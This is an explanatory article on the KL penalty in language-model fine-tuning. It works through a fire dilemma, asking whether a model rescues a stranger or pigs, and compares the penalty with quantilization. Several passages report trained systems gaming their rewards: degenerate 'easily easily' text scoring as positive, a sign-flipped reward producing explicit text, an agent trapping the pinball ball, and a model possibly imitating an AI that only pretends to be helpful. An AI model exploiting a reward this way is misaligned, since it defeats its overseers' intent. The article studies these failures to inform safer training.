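# The KL Penalty in Fine-Tuning and Language Models' Welfare Trade-offs

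## The KL penalty and the question about welfare trade-offs

When developers train a language model on feedback, the KL penalty lowers the model's score as its responses move further from those of a frozen earlier version. Developers adopted the penalty largely to keep the text readable. Some writers on AI safety think it also keeps a model's conduct close to what people ordinarily do. Welfare trade-offs, choices that benefit some people or animals but leave others worse off, are a good test of that idea because a simple rule for adding up welfare can contradict the judgment of most adults.

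### From a language model to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over all the responses it could give. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated this distribution as a policy, usually written π, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The model may answer the same question differently on two tries, so we need to measure how often it gives each answer.

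Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model imitates its sources, which is not quite what people want from an assistant. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject.

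In the next step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good example answers. Developers then build a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labelers pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and collected more than 64,000 of these choices. Their reward model gives each summary a number, and the difference between two numbers is the predicted log odds that a labeler would pick one summary over the other. The prediction can only be rough, because people often disagree about which summary is better. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

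In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in these papers, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. People preferred a small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time after this training, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only SFT.

Later methods rearrange these steps. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

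### KL divergence and the penalized objective

A reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones it trained on, and reinforcement learning can carry a policy a long way from those. Hence the penalty on distance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π0 for the reference model, the frozen copy, and π for the policy in training. For a given prompt,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π0(y) ),

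where the sum runs over every possible response y. In words: take the responses that the new policy gives, work out how much likelier each has become than it was under π0, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt describes a fire and asks whether to rescue one stranger or several pigs, and we sort every response into one of those two answers. The reference model picks the stranger 90% of the time and the pigs 10%. After training, the policy picks each half the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

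| Policy after training (stranger / pigs) | KL(π‖π0), in nats | Cost in reward if one nat costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 10% / 90% | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| 0% / 100% | 2.30 | 0.23 |

A complete reversal gives a KL divergence of only 2.30 nats because π0 already chose the pigs one time in ten, and ln 10 is 2.30. If π0 had chosen them one time in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats, and if it had never chosen them, the divergence would be infinite.

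The order of the two distributions matters. With π and π0 swapped in the formula, the even split scores 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, explains that the version with π first falls hardest on a policy that puts substantial probability where the reference model put little. That is the version developers most often use as a penalty, and it gives the objective that training tries to maximize:

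expected reward − β × KL(π‖π0),

averaged over the training prompts. The penalty weight β is the amount of reward that one nat costs. Nobody has to sum over all possible responses. The training program samples a response y, subtracts β × ln(π(y)/π0(y)) from its reward, and the average comes out right.

Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the reference model's outputs. On that scale, with β at 0.1, the penalty for the complete reversal in the table is less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so β alone is not enough to determine how far a model has moved. For experiments on writing style, they therefore used a controller that adjusted β until the policy reached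 a chosen KL divergence, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text. A divergence of 10 nats is large enough to raise a response's probability from 1 in 22,000 to nearly 1.

The choice of π0 also matters. Stiennon and colleagues used the SFT model, as did Rafailov and colleagues. Lambert reports that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. It is seldom the raw pretrained model. The penalty preserves whatever moral leanings SFT gave π0, good or bad. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes this point about offensive text. If the starting model has some probability of producing it, so does the policy that scores best under the penalized objective, and lowering that probability further means accepting a lower score.

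### One stranger and a number of pigs

In the fire example, a rescuer can reach one of two rooms before the roof falls in. One holds a stranger, the other holds N pigs, and everything else is equal. An impartial sum of welfare counts each loss by its size, no matter whose it is. If the stranger stands to lose W and each pig w, saving the pigs prevents the greater total loss as soon as N is greater than W/w. Someone who uses this sum and thinks a pig's loss is a hundredth of the stranger's must save the pigs once there are 101 of them, or 100,001 if they think it is a hundred-thousandth. A smaller w raises the number of pigs required, but some number is always enough unless w is zero.

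Most adults refuse the trade. Philosophers disagree about whether they are right to, and the mathematics of training does not settle the question. Here, "conventional human judgment" means only the distribution of answers that ordinary adults give to such choices in surveys, whether or not those answers are right.

A training reward could come to favor the sum without anyone writing it down as a rule, if labelers or an automated grader gave higher scores to answers that reason impartially about suffering. Maximizing such a reward with no penalty would push the policy towards rescuing the pigs whenever N passed the threshold. The KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from π0, which learned from text written by people, most of whom would presumably save the stranger. Hopefully, this keeps the trained model's answer roughly conventional.

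### Quantilization by accident

A commenter on an online forum states the general form of that hope, describing the KL penalty as a more mathematically elegant version of quantilization. Quantilization is a proposal for limiting optimization by having an agent sample at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, ranked by a score, instead of seeking the single best option. Both methods start from a distribution known to be reasonably safe and improve on it within a bound. The commenter says developers adopted the penalty because text turned to mush without it, not out of concern for alignment, and so ended up with quantilization by accident. The commenter warns that developers may therefore lose the safety benefit without noticing, by running many stages of reinforcement learning and penalizing each stage only for moving away from the previous stage's model. The text would stay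 sensible while the model moved further and further from where it began.

The comment is about AI systems in general and does not mention animals. If it holds for the fire example, a model that initially saves the stranger will mostly keep doing so, even under a reward that favors the pigs, as long as π0 stays fixed.

The historical part of the claim, that models trained without a KL penalty produced mush, holds up fairly well. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on signs that users were enjoying a conversation, such as positive sentiment and typed laughter, and also rewarded them for asking questions. Without a KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and ran each reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty,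 the sentences became plausible, and users' average rating for fluency rose from 2.36 to 3.24 on a seven-point scale. Ziegler and colleagues got a more extreme result when they rewarded positive sentiment without a penalty. Their model continued every story with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive. A bonus for variety in the output did not help.

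"By accident" is less fair, because distrust of the reward was among the motives from early on. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a KL penalty when teaching rules of music theory to a network that wrote melodies, partly because hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, and also to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon and colleagues gave that second reason too, and also wanted to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. This is close to the worry behind quantilization, that a score stops measuring what it should once an agent optimizes it hard enough. These researchers did not claim that the penalty would preserve anyone's moral judgments.

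Two episodes in the same papers suggest that it might not. The chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained with the penalty kept to realistic language but became markedly more cheerful and polite, because the reward favored whatever drew good reactions from users. That change was harmless. In the other episode, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, while the model was still pulled towards natural language. The team had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else. It wrote this fluently, however innocent the prompt. This anecdote comes with no KL figure, so it cannot show how much a tighter penalty would have prevented, but it does show that readable text is poor evidence that a model's conduct hasn't changed.

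Part of the warning has already come true. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that by 2026 several recipes for training agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, had no KL penalty, though he finds one in most systems that train on human feedback. Resetting π0 between stages is also documented, as part of the algorithm published in *DeepSeekMath*.

### What a judge of the claim has to check

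We need a series of checks, not just history, to tell whether the KL penalty keeps a model's choice in the fire scenario conventional. The order of the checks matters because later ones rely on earlier ones.

1. Calculate how far a given β lets the answer move when the reward favors the animals by a given amount.
2. Compare the penalty with a true quantilizer, and see whether the quantilizer's safety guarantee carries over.
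3. Find out what adults say in surveys, and whether the starting model's answers resemble theirs. Staying close to π0 is no help if π0 is already unconventional.
4. Measure the trade-offs that trained models make.
5. Trace those trade-offs back through pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. A shift that happened during SFT is not one that a penalty in the later stage could have stopped.
6. See what happens when developers lower β, reset π0 or train for longer.
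7. Make sure that a small KL divergence, averaged over ordinary prompts, does not conceal a large change on rare ones such as the fire.

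## Calculating how the penalty changes the answer to a dilemma

Given a reward and a penalty weight β, we can calculate which policy scores best under the penalized objective. For a choice between two answers, we can do this by hand and see how far a given β lets a model move from saving the stranger to saving the pigs.

### The policy that scores best

Take a single prompt, and write r(y) for the reward of response y. Training tries to maximize

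Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. The solution takes four steps.

1. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. At the best policy no such move can raise the total, so an extra sliver must be worth the same on every response. Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives that worth: r(y) − β × [ ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) + 1 ] = c, with the same number c for all responses.
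2. Solve for the logarithm: ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) = r(y)/β − (c/β + 1). The last bracket is the same for every response.
3. Take exponentials. π(y) equals π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) times some constant.
4. The probabilities add up to 1, so the constant has to be 1/Z, where Z is the sum of π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses.

The best policy is therefore

π(y) = π0(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

The best policy gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward, and Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". *EXACT* (2026), a paper on tailoring a model's answers to individual users, notes that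 the objective is strictly concave whenever β is above zero, so there is only one best policy.

A second route needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Call the policy in the formula π*. Some rearranging turns the penalized objective into

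β × ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

Training does not affect the first term. The second can only lower the total, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The only condition is that Z is finite, which is always true if the rewards have an upper limit. Heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values are too common, can make Z infinite. According to Dymetman, physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

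The rearranged objective also shows that the average reward minus the KL penalty rises as a policy gets closer to π*, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* points out. We can therefore use this number to compare two training methods, even though nobody can write π* down in full.

### Two answers

Z is a sum over every possible text, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. Fortunately it cancels when we compare two answers. Dividing the formula for "save the pigs" by the formula for "save the stranger" gives

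π(pigs) / π(stranger) = π0(pigs) / π0(stranger) × exp( Δr/β ),

where Δr is the reward for saving the pigs minus the reward for saving the stranger. The ratios on either side are odds. If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + Δr/β.

Suppose the reference model saves the pigs 2% of the time, so the odds are 2 to 98 and the log-odds are −3.89. Suppose also that the reward for saving the pigs is 1 higher than the reward for the alternative. The 2% and the 1 are made up for illustration, and realistic odds would have to come from surveys.

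| β | Shift in log-odds | Policy saves the pigs | KL(π‖π0), in nats | KL cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | +2 | 13% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | +4 | 53% | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | +10 | 99.8% | 3.89 | 0.39 |

At β = 1, the penalty works as its defenders hope, and the trained model is almost as conventional as the original. At β = 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the model saves the pigs almost every time. Yet the KL divergence is just under 3.91 nats (ln 50), the amount that a complete reversal requires here. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a larger divergence in their style experiments.

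The policy is evenly split when Δr equals 3.89 × β, which is a reward difference of 0.39 at β = 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that small penalty weights tend to define a target that concentrates on one kind of output, so the loss of variety follows from the objective rather than from a failure of training. At the paper's example of a low setting, β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.004 would cancel the reference model's whole preference for the stranger.

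GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that if two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay where π0 put them, whatever β is. They regard this as a defect, because a correct but unusual solution to a problem stays unusual. For moral judgments it is reassuring. If the graders don't care who gets rescued, the best policy keeps its 2% even under a tiny penalty. But even a slight preference can change that 2% a lot when the penalty is tiny.

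How little? Read as the log-odds of a labeler's choice, a reward difference of 1 means that labelers prefer saving the pigs 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, then, a preference that more than a quarter of the labels contradict turns a model that saves the pigs 2% of the time into one that saves them 99.8% of the time. (This holds only if the developers leave the reward on its original scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs, and a β of 0.1 means something different after rescaling.)

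### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, noticed that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales. Here π0(y) is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood of a fictional observation that the response is good, and the best policy is the posterior. If β is 1 and the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the best policy is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

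A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so Korbak and colleagues require the reward never to be positive. This is a mild restriction, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every response leaves the best policy unchanged. In the fire example, we can subtract 1 from each reward, so that saving the pigs earns 0 and saving the stranger earns −1. At β = 1, the likelihoods are then 1 and 0.37. If we sample responses from the reference model and keep every one that saves the pigs but only 37% of those that save the stranger, 5% of the kept responses save the pigs, as in the table. At β = 0.1, we keep only one in 22,000 of the responses that save the stranger, so nearly all the kept responses save the pigs.

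The inspector describes a procedure that a developer could actually run. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. They list filtering, in which the developer samples from π0 and discards unacceptable responses, as the simplest way to approximate the target without training. A developer could use it to see how a given β would change the model's answers before paying for a training run. At β = 0.1, about one sample in fifty would be accepted, which is practical for a single question.

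Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that the penalty is a principled part of the objective and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, they argue, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, which would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Some commenters on alignment research forums were not convinced. One critic replied that a model should usually give the answer that looks best in light of its beliefs instead of drawing one at random. The critic's ideal was to put what we care about into the reward and then optimize it. The critic considered staying close to web text a hack, but a useful one, because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Another commenter said that anyone who values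 diversity should write it into the objective. One defender of the penalty doubted that feedback will ever be good enough to optimize without restraint, and saw staying close to existing text as protection against errors in the feedback. Another suggested that web text may already be roughly in line with human values, so that the reward only has to adjust it, and that a good Bayesian wouldn't trust a reward model blindly.

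In the fire dilemma, the choice of β depends on whether you trust the graders or the reference model more about pigs. The reference model's prior is a hindrance if the graders are right, but if a neat argument about suffering has misled them, it is the only thing restraining the fine-tuned model. Bayes' rule can combine the two sources, but someone has to decide how much weight each deserves by choosing β.

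The likelihood exp(r/β) equals exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, so if the reward is a log-probability, β = 1 counts the evidence once and β = 0.1 counts it ten times. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues write that with no penalty the update is infinite, as if the observation were absolute truth. A reader of their work suspected that the penalties people use in practice are weak enough to resemble having seen each training example 50 times, which would correspond to a β of 0.02. Charlie Steiner argues in his forum post *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* that when the penalty is weaker than a Bayesian update would require, training pushes the model to eliminate variation that affects the score, whereas true conditioning would still produce something resembling the original text.

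Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on how to set values like β. So it makes a reasonable case for having a penalty, but gives no reason to think that the β a developer chose weighs the graders against the prior correctly.

It is also hard to know what the training conditions on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained to be helpful, which might end up imitating a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. Likewise, a reward for saving the pigs could favor text like that written by sincere animal advocates, or by people who write whatever they think a grader will reward. The two kinds of writer would give the same answer about the fire but might disagree on the next question.

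### Raising the number of pigs

So far the reward difference has been a fixed number. An impartial sum of welfare would make it depend on how many pigs are in the room. Suppose a pig's loss counts for a hundredth of the stranger's, and the reward follows the sum exactly:

Δr = 0.01 × N − 1.

The earlier example, with a difference of 1, is the case of 200 pigs. With no penalty, the best policy switches to the pigs as soon as N passes 100. With a penalty, and a reference model that saves the pigs 2% of the time however many there are, the log-odds become −3.89 + (0.01 × N − 1)/β. They reach zero at

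N = 100 + 389 × β.

The break-even number is 112 pigs at β = 0.03 (the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries), about 139 at β = 0.1, and about 489 at β = 1. A larger penalty also makes the switch more gradual. The chance of saving the pigs rises from 10% to 90% between 117 and 161 pigs at β = 0.1, and between about 270 and about 709 pigs at β = 1.

A more reluctant reference model delays the switch by less than one might expect, because only the logarithm of its odds enters the sum. These figures are again illustrations:

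| Reference model saves the pigs | Break-even number at β = 0.1 | Break-even number at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 139 | 489 |
| one time in a million | 238 | 1,482 |
| one time in a trillion | 376 | 2,863 |

The prior therefore delays the switch but does not prevent it. At β = 0.1, even a model whose prior amounts to "practically never" switches before there are 400 pigs in the room.

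Below 100 pigs, the same reward makes the model less likely to save the pigs. With one pig in the room and β at 0.1, the chance of saving it falls from 2% to about one in a million. Anyone who tested this model only on small numbers of animals would find it even more conventional than the model it started from, and would miss the switch at larger numbers.

One way a reference model could prevent the switch altogether is by giving the answer a probability of exactly zero, because the best policy multiplies that probability by another number and the result is still zero. Language models hardly ever do this. They give every token some chance, unless numerical rounding reduces it to zero or a sampling rule cuts off unlikely tokens. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy then gives every token some chance too.

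The other kind grows more reluctant to save the pigs as N rises, and does so fast enough. At β = 0.1, its odds of saving them would have to fall by about 10% with each additional pig, or by a factor of 22,000 for every hundred. At β = 1, the odds would have to fall by a factor of only 2.7 for every hundred. A model seems unlikely to learn this from human text. A person who believes that a human life comes first regardless of the numbers is equally reluctant at every N, and the table's figures are already based on equal reluctance.

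Developers can also bound the reward, which Hubinger and colleagues recommend because it limits how far the update can go. If the difference in reward can never exceed 1, any β above 0.26 keeps the pigs' share below half, no matter how many pigs there are. But the bound works by making the reward insensitive to large numbers, and developers have to know it when they choose β. A quantilizer limits how much likelier an answer can become, regardless of the size of the reward.

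### What the formula takes for granted

These calculations describe the best policy under the objective, but real training may stop well short of it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the match with Bayesian updating holds only once training has converged, and they leave open how long that takes for a language model. Rare answers are a particular obstacle because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. If the model saves the pigs 2% of the time and the program samples eight responses to the prompt, 85% of batches contain no pig-saving response. If it saves them one time in a million, the model might never produce such a response during training, although training could still shift the answer indirectly through what the model learns on other prompts.

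Training can also miss the ideal policy in the other direction. The formula assumes that π can be any distribution, but a network can represent only some. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid. When β is small and the network can't represent the ideal distribution, any gain in the share of valid outputs outweighs closeness to the reference model. Training then tends to make the network memorize one valid output, token by token, because that is an easy way to bring the share near 100%. This prediction is qualitative, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that reward maximization itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure if it is carefully tuned. In the fire example, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would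 save the pigs for the full range of reasons that the reference model sometimes gives, while a collapsed policy would repeat a single stock reply.

The formula also assumes that the reward and β stay fixed. If developers retrain the reward model halfway through, the target policy changes. Some developers also vary β during training. The controller from the early experiments, as Lambert describes it, changes β by at most 2% per step, and the final β isn't known in advance. In that case, we can calculate from the divergence instead. If the policy can diverge from the prior by at most 1 nat on this prompt, it can save the pigs at most 43% of the time, and saving them every time requires 3.91 nats. When β is zero, as in an example run that Lambert shows, r/β is undefined and the prior has no weight in the objective. He stresses that the reward-tilted formula applies only when the penalty is part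 of the training objective, which rules out many runs that train on checkable answers.

The response y is everything the model writes, including any reasoning before the verdict. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the best policy makes all the pig-saving responses more frequent by the same factor and leaves the mix of arguments within them unchanged. The two-answer rule then holds exactly, and a long chain of reasoning adds nothing to the KL divergence. Changing the reasoning as well increases the divergence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that if a policy departs from the reference at a constant share of its reasoning tokens, the divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. That paper's training method excludes the final answer's tokens from the penalty, so it is worth checking which tokens a penalty covers before relying on it.

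If the reward also depends on the reasoning, average rewards can be a very misleading guide to how the policy will change. Suppose every response that saves the stranger gets a reward of 0, as do 99% of those that save the pigs, but the remaining 1% contain an eloquent argument and get a reward of 2. The average reward for saving the pigs is then only 0.02 higher. At β = 1, the probability of saving the pigs rises only from 2% to 2.1%. At β = 0.1, it rises to more than 99.99%, nearly always with the eloquent argument, because the exponential gives almost all the weight to the few highest-scoring responses. To apply the log-odds rule to a model that reasons before it answers, we would need to know the distribution of rewards within each answer, especially how high the top rewards are.

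## Comparing the penalty with a quantilizer

Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward can make a model almost certain to save the pigs, whereas a quantilizer puts a fixed limit on that probability. The safety theorem for quantilizers relies on this limit, so the analogy holds only if the KL penalty also imposes one.

### The definition and the cap

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. She was concerned about agents that maximize a score that leaves out something their operators care about. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of her work, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, and which might crash the market in the process.

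A q-quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions, a score, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. For a language model, the actions are responses, and π0 can serve as the trusted distribution.

1. Rank all the responses by score, best first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the probabilities that π0 gives them, until the total reaches q.
3. Pick one of the responses above that line at random, in proportion to its probability under π0.

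If the cutoff falls within a response's probability mass, only the part of that mass above the cutoff counts. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates π0, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximizer that picks the best response π0 could give.

The responses above the line have a total probability of q under π0, so the quantilizer has to divide each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. A response on the line gets less than that, and those below it get nothing. Writing Q for the quantilizer's distribution, we have for every response y

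Q(y) ≤ π0(y) / q.

A 0.1-quantilizer caps each response's probability at ten times its probability under π0. If π0 saves the pigs 2% of the time, the quantilizer saves them at most 20% of the time, whether there are 200 pigs in the room or 2 million.

The safety guarantee follows in one line. Let c(y) be whatever harm a response does that the score fails to count, and suppose that c is never negative. Then

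Σ Q(y) × c(y) ≤ Σ ( π0(y)/q ) × c(y) = (1/q) × Σ π0(y) × c(y).

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm, measured by c, is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution π0, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The method's great attraction is that nobody has to know what c is. If actions drawn from π0 rarely cause harm of any kind, ten times its expected harm may still be tolerable.

### Why no other rule does better

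Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score among all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of π0 for every non-negative cost function.

The proof has two steps. First, if a policy makes some response more than 1/q times as likely as π0 does, it fails the demand in the case where all the harm comes from that response, because its expected harm is then more than 1/q times that of π0. Every acceptable policy must therefore obey the cap on every response. Second, the policy that scores highest under the cap gives the best response as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which makes it a quantilizer.

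The theorem assumes that we know only the cost's sign and its average under π0, so someone who knows more may prefer another rule. A reply to the forum question *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains that quantilizing maximizes a lower bound on true utility, given a particular assumption about how close the score is to the truth. If the score loses accuracy away from familiar cases faster than this assumption allows, it can be better to discard the very top of the ranking as well. This might matter for moral questions, where the highest-scoring texts could be those that best exploit a grader's tastes.

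The sign of the cost matters even more. Suppose 90% of π0's responses do hidden good worth 1 and the other 10% do hidden harm worth 9, so that π0 breaks even on average. If the harmful responses happen to score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer gives only those and loses 9 every time. The bound fails, because it limits the expected cost to ten times π0's average, which is still zero. The benefits that balanced the harm under π0 have disappeared, and the average harm has grown tenfold. MIRI lists this among the known limits of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

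### When imitating or maximizing is safer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyzes the case where costs can be negative. He splits true performance into an explicit reward that the agent can see and an implicit reward that it can't. Human demonstrations supply the trusted distribution, and he assumes their average implicit reward is at least −k. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how good or bad a single action's implicit reward can be.

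| Implicit reward of any one action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Performance it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Never above b, but may be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizing | Its average explicit reward − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q |
| Never below −b, but may be arbitrarily good | Maximizing the explicit reward or imitating, depending on the numbers | Highest explicit reward − b, or the demonstrations' average explicit reward − k |
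| No limit in either direction | Imitating | The demonstrations' average explicit reward − k |

Setting b = 0 in the first row gives Taylor's theorem. With b = 1, k = 0 and q = 0.1, the last term is a loss of 9, as in the example above. So the guarantee weakens quickly if we allow that ordinary behavior may do good that the score misses.

Carey also warns about methods that add an imitation term to the reward and then choose the single action with the highest total. Such a method may choose an action that the demonstrators almost never take, and that action could be arbitrarily bad. The ideal policy under a KL penalty avoids this particular objection because it spreads its probability over many responses. A policy that has collapsed onto one stock reply is closer to the case he warns about.

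He then tried quantilization on three games, giving the agent a misleading reward in each. In Mountain Car the agent should reach a finish line quickly, but the reward is for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward, but the reward is for leaning forward. In Video Pinball the reward is the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer wants to forbid. In all three, reinforcement learning produced agents that pursued the misleading reward instead of the intended goal. The quantilizers were networks that imitated only the top-scoring fraction of the human games.

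The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning in every game. They substantially beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is too strong if imitation counts as a baseline. Awkwardly, quantilization did not do best in Video Pinball, the one game where the theorem applies. Carey points out that the theorem describes an exact quantilizer, whereas his networks only approximated one from a limited sample. There were 380 pinball games to learn from, so the top tenth is 38 games, which isn't many for a deep network.

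### One answer in ten thousand

Suppose π0 gives the highest-scoring answer once in 10,000 tries.

A 0.1-quantilizer gives this answer with probability at most 1 in 1,000. So does best-of-10 sampling, which draws ten responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest score. The answer can be kept only if it is among the ten draws, and the chance of that is at most ten times 1 in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to any answer and any n, so best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under π0. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for best-of-n probabilities, which also implies this cap.

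Now consider a policy whose only restriction is its KL divergence. Every response a 0.1-quantilizer gives is ten times as likely as before (apart from one that straddles the line), so its KL divergence from π0 is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Allow another policy the same 2.30 nats and let it use them as it likes. It can give our answer a probability x and shrink all the others in proportion, which results in a divergence of

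x × ln( x/0.0001 ) + (1 − x) × ln( (1 − x)/0.9999 ).

This reaches 2.30, the quantilizer's KL divergence, when x is 0.32. The policy then gives the answer about a third of the time, roughly 3,200 times as often as π0.

| Method | An answer π0 gives once in 10,000 | An answer π0 gives once in a million | KL(π‖π0), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | at most 0.1% | at most 0.001% | 2.30 |
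| Best-of-10 | at most 0.1% | at most 0.001% | at most 1.40 |
| Penalized optimum, rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.434 | at most 0.1% | at most 0.001% | below 2.30 |
| Any policy within 2.30 nats | at most 32% | at most 20% | at most 2.30 |

The third column shows the difference best. When the answer becomes a hundred times rarer, the quantilizer's ceiling falls a hundredfold, but the ceiling under a KL limit falls only from 32% to 20%. It falls less because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, and logarithms grow slowly.

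The 32% policy is the best policy under the penalized objective when the reward is 1 for this answer and 0 for all others, and β is about 0.12. This penalty is stronger than in the early summarization experiments, so the policy is not a contrived worst case.

There is one situation in which the penalty does impose a cap. The best policy multiplies each probability by exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the responses of π0, so it can't be smaller than the value for the lowest reward. Hence

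π(y) / π0(y) ≤ exp( (highest reward − lowest reward) / β ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a β of 0.434 makes this cap 10, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer's. The cost bound then carries over, with 10 in place of 1/q. But at β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000, and a guarantee that the model will do at most 22,000 times as much harm as π0 is almost useless. Reward models also usually have no highest or lowest score. If developers scale the reward to a standard deviation of 1 and clip it at three standard deviations on either side of the mean, the range is 6, and a cap of 10 requires a β of 2.6.

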